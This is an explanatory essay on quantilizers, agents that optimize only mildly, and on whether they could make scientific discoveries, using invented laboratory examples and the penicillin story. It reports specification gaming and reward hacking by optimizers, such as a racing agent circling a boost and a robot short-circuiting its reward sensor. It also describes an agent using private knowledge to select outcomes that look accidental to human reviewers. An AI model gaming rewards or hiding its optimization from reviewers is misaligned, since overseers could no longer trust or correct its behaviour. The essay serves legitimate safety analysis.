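# Unsurprising actions with surprising outcomes: quantilizers, anomalies and the return of optimization

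## What a quantilizer is and what its safety bound promises

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that optimizes only to a limited degree. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, usually an estimate of how likely a human would be to take each one, and draws at random from the better-scoring part of it, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the action it expects to score best. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Under certain assumptions, the expected harm from a quantilizer is provably at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the humans whose behaviour it draws on.

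That guarantee restricts the agent's actions but not what it may observe. Suppose a laboratory has a quantilizer run its routine assays, one of which measures how strongly forty known compounds slow an enzyme. The plate also has control wells, which hold solvent but no compound, so the enzyme in them should run at full speed. The enzyme in one control well has almost stopped. The agent has done only what a technician would routinely do, yet it now has a result that nobody expected and must decide what to do next.

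How many discoveries could such an agent make in this way? If it repeatedly chooses which odd results deserve further work, does that bring back the strong optimization that Taylor's design keeps out, along with its danger? No paper seems to be devoted to this question, so an answer has to start from what the quantilizer's guarantee covers.

### The trouble with maximizing

The standard model of an ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer. Its designers write a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent averages those numbers, weighting each outcome by how likely the action is to produce it, and takes the action with the highest average.

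The risk comes from damage that the designers forgot to include in the objective. Such damage doesn't lower an action's score, so an action that gains one extra point and does enormous unlisted damage still ranks first. Taylor's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Milder cases have already occurred. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program trained on the racing game Coastrunners that maximized its score by moving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

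Suppose the utility function in the laboratory example depends only on the chance of explaining the odd well within a month. A maximizer would then accept any disruption to the rest of the building to raise that chance by one percentage point.

### The rule, applied to ten actions

The table lists ten actions the agent might take next, with invented figures. Expected utility is the percentage chance that the action leads to an explanation within a month. The base distribution, γ, gives the share of human technicians who would take each action. Learning those shares from data is a separate problem. The last two columns give the probability that a quantilizer takes each action, for two values of its only parameter, q.

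| Action after the odd reading | Expected utility | γ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel other groups' bookings and run every shared instrument on the problem | 95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Test every reagent lot in the building | 80 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Analyse the solvent by mass spectrometry | 70 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Repeat the assay with fresh solvent | 60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
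| Repeat the assay unchanged | 45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a senior colleague | 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate the plate reader | 35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the well out and report the rest | 10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Note the reading and move on | 5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Discard the plate | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, as the table does, then works down the list, adding up the γ column until the total reaches q. The portion counted is the top fraction q of human behaviour. The agent draws one action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the human shares.

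With q = 0.1, the shares of the first three actions add up to 0.05. Repeating the assay with fresh solvent has a share of 0.15, but only 0.05 of it counts, because the total cannot exceed 0.1. Dividing each counted share by 0.1 gives the probabilities in the fourth column. With q = 0.01, the shares of the first two actions add up to exactly 0.01. At q = 1 the agent imitates the technicians, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions that some human might take.

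MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make precise the idea of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough result. An old objection to satisficing agents is that one might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer mostly avoids this problem because hardly any human would respond to an odd reading by building an unrestricted optimizer. But if one technician in a million would do it, and if it scored higher than anything else on the list, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it one time in ten thousand.

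### The bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For actions above the cutoff, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q. For actions below it, Q(a) is zero. The action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, and this can never be more than γ(a)/q, because that action and the ones above it together make up at least q of the base distribution. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

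Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the utility function leaves out, and take it to be zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected hidden cost of running the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of letting humans act. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

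Suppose that cancelling the other groups' bookings ruins their experiments and does one unit of damage, while the other nine actions do none. One technician in a thousand would cancel them, so the expected damage from a human is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the bound limits the agent's expected damage to 0.1. The agent reaches this limit exactly, because it cancels the bookings one time in ten, as the table shows. A maximizer cancels them every time, so its expected damage is 1.

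The ceiling is relative to human behaviour, and this matters a good deal when the damage is severe. If cancelling the bookings were a catastrophe, its probability would have gone from one in a thousand to one in ten, and the guarantee would have held throughout. Once q is as small as the human probability of the catastrophe, the ceiling reaches certainty and the bound no longer limits anything. Whether a small q is worth having therefore depends on how bad the hidden harm could be. If the damage is worth 1,000 points of utility, the same ten actions give these results:

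| Who acts | Expected utility | Expected hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human technicians | 39.1 | 1 | 38.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 66.2 | 10 | 56.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 81.5 | 100 | −18.5 |
| Maximizer | 95 | 1,000 | −905 |

The milder quantilizer beats the technicians, while the stronger one does worse than leaving the assay alone. These are the worst results each quantilizer could get under any arrangement of hidden costs with the same human average.

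### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Other designs also mix imitation with optimization, but Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal in one setting. If all one knows about the hidden cost is that it is never negative and how large it is on average under the base distribution, no other rule achieves more utility for the same worst-case guarantee. Carey restates the result with a proof.

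For any rule for choosing actions, the worst case is that all of the hidden harm comes from the action whose probability the rule raises most relative to the probability that a human would choose it. The worst case thus depends on one number, the largest ratio between the rule's probability and the human one. If that ratio is capped at 1/q, a rule gets the most utility by raising the best action's probability to 1/q times the human one, then doing the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

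Suppose an agent subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour from its utility and, as a result, always chooses mass spectrometry. Its expected utility is 70. Since 4 per cent of technicians would choose mass spectrometry, the agent is 25 times as likely as a technician to do so, and its hidden cost could be 25 times the human level. A quantilizer with q = 0.04 has the same worst case and an expected utility of about 73.

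The comparison becomes far more lopsided when the set of possible actions is very large. As the actions approach a continuum, the probability that a human would take any exact one approaches zero, so the ratio for an agent that always chooses a single action grows without limit. Carey concludes that methods that maximize a weighted sum of an imitation score and a task score can cause arbitrarily severe losses, because they also choose a single action. The quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its randomness.

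### Measuring selection in bits

The parameter q can be expressed in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggested measuring how strongly a process optimizes by taking the probability that a random pick would do at least as well, then the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. Hitting the top tenth takes about 3.3 bits, and the top hundredth about 6.6. For a quantilizer, this selection pressure is log2(1/q) bits. Each additional bit halves q and so doubles the ceiling on hidden cost. However, Yudkowsky's measure ranks outcomes, while a quantilizer's bits measure how selective it is among actions.

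The related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For an agent, it is the average of log2(Q(a)/γ(a)) over the actions the agent takes. A quantilizer's divergence from the base distribution is at most log2(1/q) bits, and exactly that when no action straddles the cutoff.

A small divergence from the base distribution does not alone give the safety bound. Suppose an agent copies humans faithfully, except that one time in a hundred it takes an action that humans take one time in a million. Its divergence from the human distribution is only about 0.12 bits, but it takes that action ten thousand times as often as humans do. The bound depends on the largest such ratio, while the divergence is an average that can stay small even when the ratio for a rare action is large.

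### Best-of-n

Few people could write down γ for a real task, but anyone with a model that imitates humans can draw samples from it. They can then easily build something similar to a quantilizer by drawing n samples and taking the one with the highest score. Engineers use this procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to improve language models' answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as the most widely used way of aligning a model's output at the time of use, without further training.

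Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q. An action can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times the human level. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that an action wins. It is the nth power of the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the action, minus the nth power of the chance that a single draw scores strictly lower. For the ten laboratory actions and n = 100, the cancelled bookings have a 9.5 per cent chance, against 10 per cent for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. Testing reagent lots has a 54 per cent chance and mass spectrometry 36. Unlike the quantilizer, best-of-n has no sharp cutoff, so ordinary actions keep a small chance.

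Researchers had commonly given the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed one bit, which is the divergence of always giving the better answer, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the truth when each answer is improbable and n is not too large. At n = 100 it gives about 5.2 bits, somewhat less than the 6.6 bits of the quantilizer with the same ceiling of 100.

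Experience with best-of-n also supports the concern behind Taylor's design. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the method's failures to reward models that are accurate only on typical samples from the base model, so heavy selection finds atypical samples that are scored wrongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold" for best-of-n and similar methods, beyond which more selection distorts the output further without increasing true reward. In the laboratory figures, net value likewise rises from 38.1 to 56.2 and then falls below zero. The bound limits how fast expected harm can grow with more selection, but it does not show when net value will start to fall.

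### What the bound assumes

The guarantee is useful only if the average hidden cost of human behaviour is small, because the bound is a multiple of that average. If technicians' ordinary actions had an expected hidden cost of 0.2, the bound would be 20, which is too high to be reassuring. Carey states this requirement as a condition on teaching. The humans must show in their behaviour whatever the designers leave out of the utility function, so that the average hidden effect of their actions is no worse than some small loss k.

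The bound also assumes, less obviously, that hidden effects are never beneficial. Multiplying an inequality by the hidden cost c(a) preserves it only if c(a) is not negative, but real actions often have benefits that no utility function lists. In the table, one technician in five would ask a senior colleague. Asking also tells a second person about the reading, though it has only a middling chance of explaining it. Both quantilizers drop this action entirely, and so lose that benefit.

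Carey works out how much this weakens the guarantee. If no action has a hidden benefit larger than b, the expected hidden loss can be as high as k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01 as before, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 raises the bound from 0.1 to 10. The loss reaches 10 if, for example, 99 per cent of human behaviour carries a hidden benefit of 0.1 and the top-scoring 1 per cent carries a hidden loss of 10. The human average is then a loss of just 0.001, but the quantilizer draws only from the top-scoring 1 per cent, so its expected loss is 10.

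If hidden benefits have a known limit, quantilizing still gives the best possible guarantee, even if that guarantee is poor. But Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large and hidden losses cannot, the best guarantee comes from pure optimization or pure imitation, depending on the numbers. If both can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when common human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games, where the factor of 1/q can compound from one decision to the next. The first problem is a concern in research, because a single ordinary experiment may turn out to be very valuable to people the utility function doesn't account for.

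Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks, each with a deliberately faulty reward: a car that has to climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, the pure optimizer gamed the faulty reward and did badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers beat it. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation with the hopping robot. On the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Carey claims in the abstract that they outperformed the baselines on all three. Scarce data may partly explain the shortfall, since the pinball agents learned from 380 human games, and the top hundredth of those is fewer than four. Pinball was the only task whose hidden effects were pure costs, so it was the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

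## Improbable actions and improbable observations

MIRI's examples of what a quantilizer should avoid are strategies. An agent tasked with curing cancer might lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, and a very capable agent might seize control of resources. If the base distribution assigns such strategies low probability, the quantilizer will rarely adopt them. A control well in which the enzyme has almost stopped working is also improbable, but it is an observation rather than something the agent chose, and the base distribution assigns probabilities only to actions.

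### Why the observations cancel

The difference becomes exact when one looks at whole histories, meaning sequences in which actions and observations alternate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, get the probability of a history by multiplying factors from two sources. The agent's policy gives the chance of each action, given everything the agent has seen so far. The environment gives the chance of each new state and of the rewards that come with it. If states and rewards together count as observations, a quantilizer produces a history h with probability

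P_Q(h) = Π Q(aᵢ | past) × Π T(oᵢ | past, aᵢ)

Here Π means multiplying over all the steps, Q(aᵢ | past) is the chance that the quantilizer takes action aᵢ after what has happened so far, and T(oᵢ | past, aᵢ) is the chance that the world then responds with observation oᵢ. A human in the same laboratory produces the same history with probability

P_γ(h) = Π γ(aᵢ | past) × Π T(oᵢ | past, aᵢ)

Everitt and colleagues do not compare a quantilizer with a human in this way, but their formula allows it. Both expressions contain the same T factors, because the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Dividing one expression by the other removes them:

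P_Q(h) / P_γ(h) = Π Q(aᵢ | past) / γ(aᵢ | past)

Only the probabilities of choices remain in the ratio. Suppose that 30 per cent of technicians would run the routine assay on a given morning, that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 runs it with probability 0.6, and that a control well fails in this way once in 100,000 assays. After such a failure, the agent repeats the assay with fresh solvent at the rates given in the earlier table of ten actions.

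| Step | Technician | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the routine assay | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Enzyme in a control well almost stops | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Repeat with fresh solvent | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Whole history | 0.00000045 | 0.000003 | 6.7 |

If the failure had a one-in-a-billion chance instead, both figures in the bottom row would be 10,000 times smaller, and the ratio would still be 6.7.

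The agent's two choices depart from human behaviour by 1 and about 1.7 bits, well within the 3.3 bits that q = 0.1 allows for each decision. The reading had a probability of about 2 to the power of minus 16.6, or about 16.6 bits of surprise. Those bits don't count towards the agent's allowance, which limits only its actions. A very cautious quantilizer can therefore make observations as improbable as those of a reckless one.

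The cancellation depends on the world responding to the agent and the human in the same way. A senior colleague might take an odd reading less seriously from a machine, in which case the T factor for the colleague's answer would differ between the two histories. The cancellation also requires γ to describe what technicians would do after seeing the same failed well, which is hard to estimate if few technicians have seen one.

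Over several decisions the ratios multiply, and the product can grow large in a long research programme. An agent can avoid this by choosing once, at the start, how it will respond to everything that might happen. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy (2018) works out such a design for a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy represents the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function and shows that the resulting policy can always be chosen to depend only on the current state. In that setting, the agent can therefore respond to a strange state without considering how unlikely it was to get there.

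### One ceiling for every outcome

For a single choice the ratio is at most 1/q, and this limits what can come of the choice as well as the choice itself. Let E be any event, and let P(E | a) be the chance that it follows action a. Then

P_Q(E) = Σ Q(a)P(E | a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)P(E | a) = (1/q) · P_γ(E)

Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) bounds only the hidden cost. Replacing the hidden cost c(a) with P(E | a) extends the bound to outcomes. Probabilities are never negative, so this version needs no assumption about whether an action's hidden effects are harmful or beneficial.

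Among 1,000 technicians, ten make the choices that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from. If those choices led to an explosion half the time, about five of the ten technicians would cause one. The human explosion rate would then be at least 0.5 per cent, so the agent's rate of 50 per cent is at most 100 times the human rate. The agent only takes actions that some humans already take, so an outcome that is common for the agent cannot be extremely rare for humans.

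The event can also be a discovery. If a technician's choice of experiment leads to an important new effect once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds one at most once in 100. If the human rate is one in a billion, the agent's is at most one in ten million. Carey mentions Taylor's worry about "butterfly effects", in which an ordinary action has complicated consequences long afterwards. The same bound applies to these, as long as everything after the agent's choice counts as the world's response to it.

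Rare events have no comparable floor, since a benefit that comes only from actions the quantilizer drops will never occur. One of Carey's conditions for using a quantilizer is therefore that it must not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody has noticed. Another is that doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q must be enough for the task. A single choice by a quantilizer can thus make lucky human discoveries more frequent, up to a limit, but cannot produce discoveries that humans would never stumble on.

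### At human rates?

A quantilizer can make chance discoveries at up to 1/q times the human rate, even though it acts much as humans do and encounters the same surprises. How close it gets to that limit depends on what its utility function rewards.

Suppose a laboratory could run any of 1,000 experiments, and technicians are equally likely to choose each one. In 990 of them, the chance of an anomaly is 0.001. The other ten involve a poorly understood reaction, and the chance is 0.1. A technician sees an anomaly with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.2 per cent. Those ten experiments make up one per cent of the choices but account for about half of the anomalies.

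A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the ten highest-scoring experiments. The table shows how often it observes an anomaly under different utility functions, with a milder quantilizer and a maximizer for comparison.

| Who chooses | What the utility function rewards | Chance of an anomaly | Ceiling from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | – | 0.2% | – |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Clean, predictable data | 0.1% | 19.9% |
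| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Something unrelated to anomalies | 0.2% on average | 19.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Chance of an anomaly | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Chance of an anomaly | 10% | 19.9% |
| Maximizer | Chance of an anomaly | 10% | None |

The phrase "at human rates" fits only the agent whose utility function is unrelated to anomalies, and only as an average over many possible rankings. Most rankings leave all ten volatile experiments out of the top ten, which gives an anomaly rate of 0.1 per cent. About one ranking in eleven puts a single volatile experiment in the top ten, which raises the rate to 1.1 per cent.

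When the agent ranks experiments by their chance of producing an anomaly, it sees about 50 times as many anomalies as a technician does. Still, one in a thousand technicians would have picked the same experiment that day. The strong selection is visible only in the rate of anomalies, and the agent's requests for reagents would look ordinary to anyone who read them.

The maximizer finds no more anomalies than the quantilizer with q = 0.01, because the ten volatile experiments are equally good by its standard and no other experiment is better. But the maximizer always runs the same one, so its hidden cost could be 1,000 times the human level, compared with at most 100 times for the quantilizer. On these figures, quantilization preserves some safety without giving up any anomalies.

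A designer can end up in the bottom half of the table without explicitly rewarding anomalies. A utility function that rewards learning as much as possible about the enzyme would also favour experiments with uncertain results, so the volatile ones would rise in the ranking. How closely a utility function tracks the chance of an anomaly is therefore an empirical question that the value of q does not settle.

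### Surprising to whom?

So far the agent has known only that some experiments are more likely than others to go strangely, but it might know much more. Suppose one of 1,000 equally popular experiments will set off an extraordinary reaction, and no human knows which. A technician runs that experiment once in 1,000 tries. An agent that understands chemistry better has worked out which one it is, and its utility function rewards the reaction. With q = 0.01, the agent runs that experiment one time in ten.

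The technicians see an ordinary experiment produce an astonishing result. The agent expected that result and chose the experiment to get it. To the technicians this looks like luck, and reviewing the choice alone would not show otherwise, because all 1,000 experiments are equally routine.

The outcome bound still holds here. Let s be the fact that only the agent knows, namely which experiment hides the reaction. For every s, the agent takes no action more than 1/q times as often as humans do. Humans cannot act on s, so their choices do not depend on it. The outcome bound therefore holds for each s, and also for any weighted average over them. With q = 0.01, the agent's private knowledge has raised the chance of the reaction from 0.001 to 0.1, a factor of 100, and further knowledge could not raise it more. A maximizer with the same knowledge would set off the reaction every time.

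This protection is lost if γ doesn't estimate what people would do with the information they actually have. Suppose the designers tried to improve γ by estimating what technicians would do if they knew everything the agent knows. Those technicians might all go straight for the reaction. The human rate would then be close to one, and a ceiling of 100 times that rate would exclude nothing.

Human surprise is also a poor guide to the limit, because the limit depends on how often humans would actually cause an event, not how often they expect to. If technicians believe they have a one in a billion chance of causing the reaction, they may conclude that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance. But if the true human rate is one in 1,000, the limit is one in ten. The guarantee implies that anything a quantilizer often does by a single choice is something humans would sometimes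 do by accident, but it doesn't imply that the quantilizer did it by accident.

### Improbable, unexpected and surprising

Improbability alone does not make an observation an anomaly. Suppose each of the forty compounds on the plate could give any of a hundred equally likely readings. Every possible set of forty readings then has a chance of one in 10⁸⁰, yet the technician who records one is not surprised.

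In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman describe a Tennessee couple, the Robinsons, who win a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Strangers have no reason to be surprised, because some ticket-holder was going to win. But the win becomes surprising if the Robinsons are your friends, if they had promised the money to research that then finds a vaccine, if Nostradamus predicted their win centuries ago, or if they won $533 million on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 p.m. The odds of the draw stay much the same, but each change makes the win significant to someone, whether personally, morally, as a reason to revise beliefs, or as a striking pattern. On their account, surprise is fitting when a fact is significant to a person who did not expect it and had no good reason to.

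Earlier philosophers had tried to explain surprise without appealing to significance. According to Baras and Na'aman, Paul Horwich held that a surprising event casts doubt on what one believed about the circumstances, and George Schlesinger held that it must both be improbable in itself and belong to an improbable kind. Both ideas fit the failed control well. It casts doubt on the belief that the solvent does not affect the enzyme, and "a control well out of range" is a rare kind of result, whereas every result is "some set of forty readings". Baras and Na'aman object that such accounts make surprise depend only on probabilities, beliefs and expectations, and so cannot explain why the Robinsons' friends should be more surprised than strangers.

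They also say that a surprising fact need not be improbable. For example, 1/89 is the sum of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0002, 0.00003, 0.000005 and so on, where the digits follow the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. This is necessarily true, so standard probability theory gives it a probability of one, but it still surprises people when they first see it. An AI system that proved such a result would produce a surprise without any improbable observation.

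For the quantilizer, whether an observation is improbable and whether it is significant are separate questions. The cancellation holds for every observation, dull or astonishing, because it depends only on probabilities. But a designer who wants an agent to look for anomalies cannot tell it to prefer improbable results, since every sufficiently detailed result is improbable. The designer has to judge which kinds of result are significant and specify them. The 1,000-experiment example depends on such a judgement, because it gives each experiment a single chance of "an anomaly". Once the judgement is part of the utility function, the agent will select for it, including any mistakes it contains.

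Whether a result is surprising also depends on what people know about the agent. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who comes home on their birthday, sees their friends' bicycles lined up outside and is still surprised by the party, though they shouldn't be. Similarly, technicians who know that an agent ranks experiments by their chance of an odd result should expect a run of odd results, not see it as remarkable luck.

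Even an agent with excellent foresight cannot plan for everything, and a distinction drawn by the philosopher Mary Morgan helps show where the limit lies. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, explain it by comparing experiments with computer simulations. A simulation can surprise the scientist who built it, because nobody can follow all the consequences of its assumptions, but someone with enough patience could trace the result back to them. Morgan calls this mere surprise. An experiment can also confound, meaning its result is "both surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory". French and Murphy give Becquerel's discovery of spontaneous radioactivity from fogged photographic plates as an example of a surprising phenomenon that deserves investigation.

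The hidden reaction among 1,000 experiments was only a surprise in Morgan's sense, not a confounding result. It followed from chemistry that the agent understood and the technicians did not, so the agent could deliberately select it. An agent can't select a particular confounding result, because no theory available to it predicts one, but it can choose experiments that make one more likely. Morgan's condition is that the experimenter must not control the set-up so tightly that the theory and the rules of the experiment settle what happens. The ten volatile experiments met this condition better than the rest, and the agent could prefer them without knowing what it would find.

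French and Murphy think Morgan's distinction is too sharp. They argue that a thought experiment or a derivation can disrupt a field as productively as a new phenomenon, and they cite Einstein's derivation of E = mc². They add that much depends on what counts as the given realm of theory. If they are right, an agent that only works out what existing theory implies could still upset that theory, and it could foresee some of the most consequential results.

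### Limiting outcomes instead of actions

So far we have assumed that the quantilizer draws from a distribution over actions. Some descriptions limit outcomes instead, which leads to different conclusions about discovery.

LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on agents that do not try too hard, gives a rough account of this kind. The quantilizer first estimates what would happen if it took a null action, in effect doing nothing, and then tries to bring about an outcome from, say, the best one per cent of those possibilities, without aiming at any particular one. The entry justifies this with an imagined adversary who may make some outcomes terrible, as long as the expected result of doing nothing stays tolerable. Outcomes that are very improbable under the status quo contribute little to that expectation, so the adversary can make them as bad as it likes. A quantilizer that guards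 against such an adversary must therefore avoid narrowing the future too much, even towards something very good. The entry counts this as a drawback, because the quantilizer's policies would fall short of good long-run outcomes if those are very improbable given the status quo.

Suppose the cause of the failed well has a one in 10,000 chance of coming to light within a year if the agent does nothing, and a one in five chance if technicians follow up the failure in their usual way. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline. It may therefore raise the chance to at most one in 100 if the baseline is doing nothing. The bound imposes no limit when the baseline is what technicians do, because 100 times one in five is greater than 1. An agent with the do-nothing baseline must hold back from an explanation that ordinary laboratory work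 would often reach.

The objection therefore has much less force against Taylor's original design. A quantilizer over human actions also misses some good outcomes, but only those that humans would hardly ever reach. It can follow an ordinary experiment to a result that nobody would have predicted from the status quo, because each step is one that people take. The adversary in the wiki entry could have made that result terrible, and an agent that looks only at actions is protected only by the guarantee that it reaches such results at most 1/q times as often as humans would. MIRI mentions Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilization, which goes some way towards limiting outcomes. It requires low impact only within a specified domain, in the hope of keeping more of the benefits of maximizing elsewhere.

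Everitt and colleagues move the choice to states of the world for a different reason. They worry about false rewards. A household robot, for example, might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and registers the maximum score. Their simplest quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold, goes there and stays. The agent does well if genuine high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach and remain in any state, its average reward falls short of the ideal by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

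Counting states can give a very different result from counting actions. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a single corrupt state that displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. With 100 actions, 99 lead to the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues show that two common ways of adding randomness to a learning agent leave it there almost always. Their own agent chooses between the two high-reward states with equal probability. A quantilizer that gave all 100 actions equal weight and drew from the top half would always end up in the corrupt state. Weighting actions by how often people take them would help only if very few people took the 99 bad ones.

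Sampling whole policies has the same weakness, because many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. For environments where the agent cannot stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues therefore look for policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They offer this version for theoretical purposes only, because running it would take far too much data and computation.

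They did test the simpler agent on a small grid of tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four others were worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and the quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 both observed rewards of about 0.92. Q-learning's average true reward was about 0.01, while the quantilizing agent's was 0.77. The method needs many good states for the random draw to land on, and with only one good tile the same quantilizing agent collected 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.38, though the results varied widely from run to run.

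The outcome bound does not apply to an agent of this kind, because there is no human rate to compare it with. Among states that display a high enough reward, it is as likely to choose one that no technician would reach in a lifetime as a routine one. It also could not come across an anomaly the way a technician does, because it visits every state before choosing. In a laboratory, it would have to try everything once, including things a technician would know to leave alone. This works mathematically only because Everitt and colleagues assume an environment without traps, where the agent can always get back from any state it has visited.

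## The case that ordinary experiments lead to discoveries

An agent that draws on human behaviour can do what scientists already do instead of trying everything. Scientists have made some famous discoveries by noticing an odd result in a routine experiment. If routine acts were enough for them, a quantilizer limited to such acts could make the same kind of discovery, and could make it sooner by running more experiments.

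On this view, discoverers don't need to think in unusual ways either. *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* (Dunbar and Klahr, 2012) quotes Francis Crick's remark that the path to the double helix was, "scientifically speaking, fairly commonplace". Crick thought the important thing was the structure of DNA, not how it was found. Dunbar and Klahr also describe a computer program that Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon based on the diaries of Hans Krebs, who discovered the urea cycle. A key rule of thumb in the program was to focus on unusual findings. A model trained on the behaviour of scientists could presumably learn such rules.

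### Penicillin, step by step

In the summer of 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying how colonies of staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds, varied in appearance. He left some culture plates on his bench and went on holiday. When he returned in early September, mould had grown on one of them, as often happens to old plates. But the colonies near the mould had turned transparent and were dissolving.

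That sight depended on several coincidences. Penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so a mould that lands among mature colonies usually leaves them intact. Ronald Hare, a former colleague of Fleming's, later argued from weather records that a cool spell had let the mould grow first, and that warmer days had then let the bacteria grow. The spore may have drifted up from a mould specialist's laboratory on the floor below.

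Fleming grew the mould in broth and tested the broth on other bacteria. The broth stopped several that cause serious disease, including streptococci and the diphtheria bacillus, and did no evident harm to a rabbit or to mice. He named the active substance penicillin and published his results in 1929. His assistants could not purify it, because it kept losing its strength, and he used it mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of cultures.

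Nearly ten years later, the pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain, both at Oxford, searched the literature for antibacterial substances made by microbes and chose to study penicillin, among others. With their colleague Norman Heatley, they extracted a powder that was mostly impurities, but mice tolerated it. On 25 May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days but died after the supply ran out; later patients recovered.

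The table separates what these people did from what they saw. Its entries are judgements, since nobody surveyed the bacteriologists of the time.

| Step | Was the action unusual? | Was the observation unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming grows staphylococci and leaves the plates on his bench | No, though a tidier colleague might have cleared them away | – |
| He looks over the old plates | No | Yes: colonies near a mould are dissolving |
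| He keeps the mould and grows more of it | Somewhat: many would have thrown out a spoiled plate | No |
| He tests the broth on bacteria and animals | No, these were standard tests | Yes: it stops dangerous bacteria and spares the animals |
| His assistants try to purify it | No | No: unstable extracts were a common disappointment |
| Florey and Chain choose penicillin from the literature | Somewhat: few others were working on it | – |
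| The Oxford team extracts a crude powder | Yes for a bacteriologist, less so for a biochemist | Yes: mice tolerate a very impure drug |
| They test it on infected mice | No | Yes: every treated mouse survives the night |
| They turn a university department into a small penicillin factory | Yes | No |

The appearance of the plate is probably the rarest event in the table, but Fleming did nothing rare to bring it about. The weather and the spore would not count towards a quantilizer's selection pressure. Keeping the mould was a less common action, but a quantilizer could have done that too. If one bacteriologist in fifty would have kept it, an agent with q = 0.02 could have kept it every time, provided its utility function ranked that option first.

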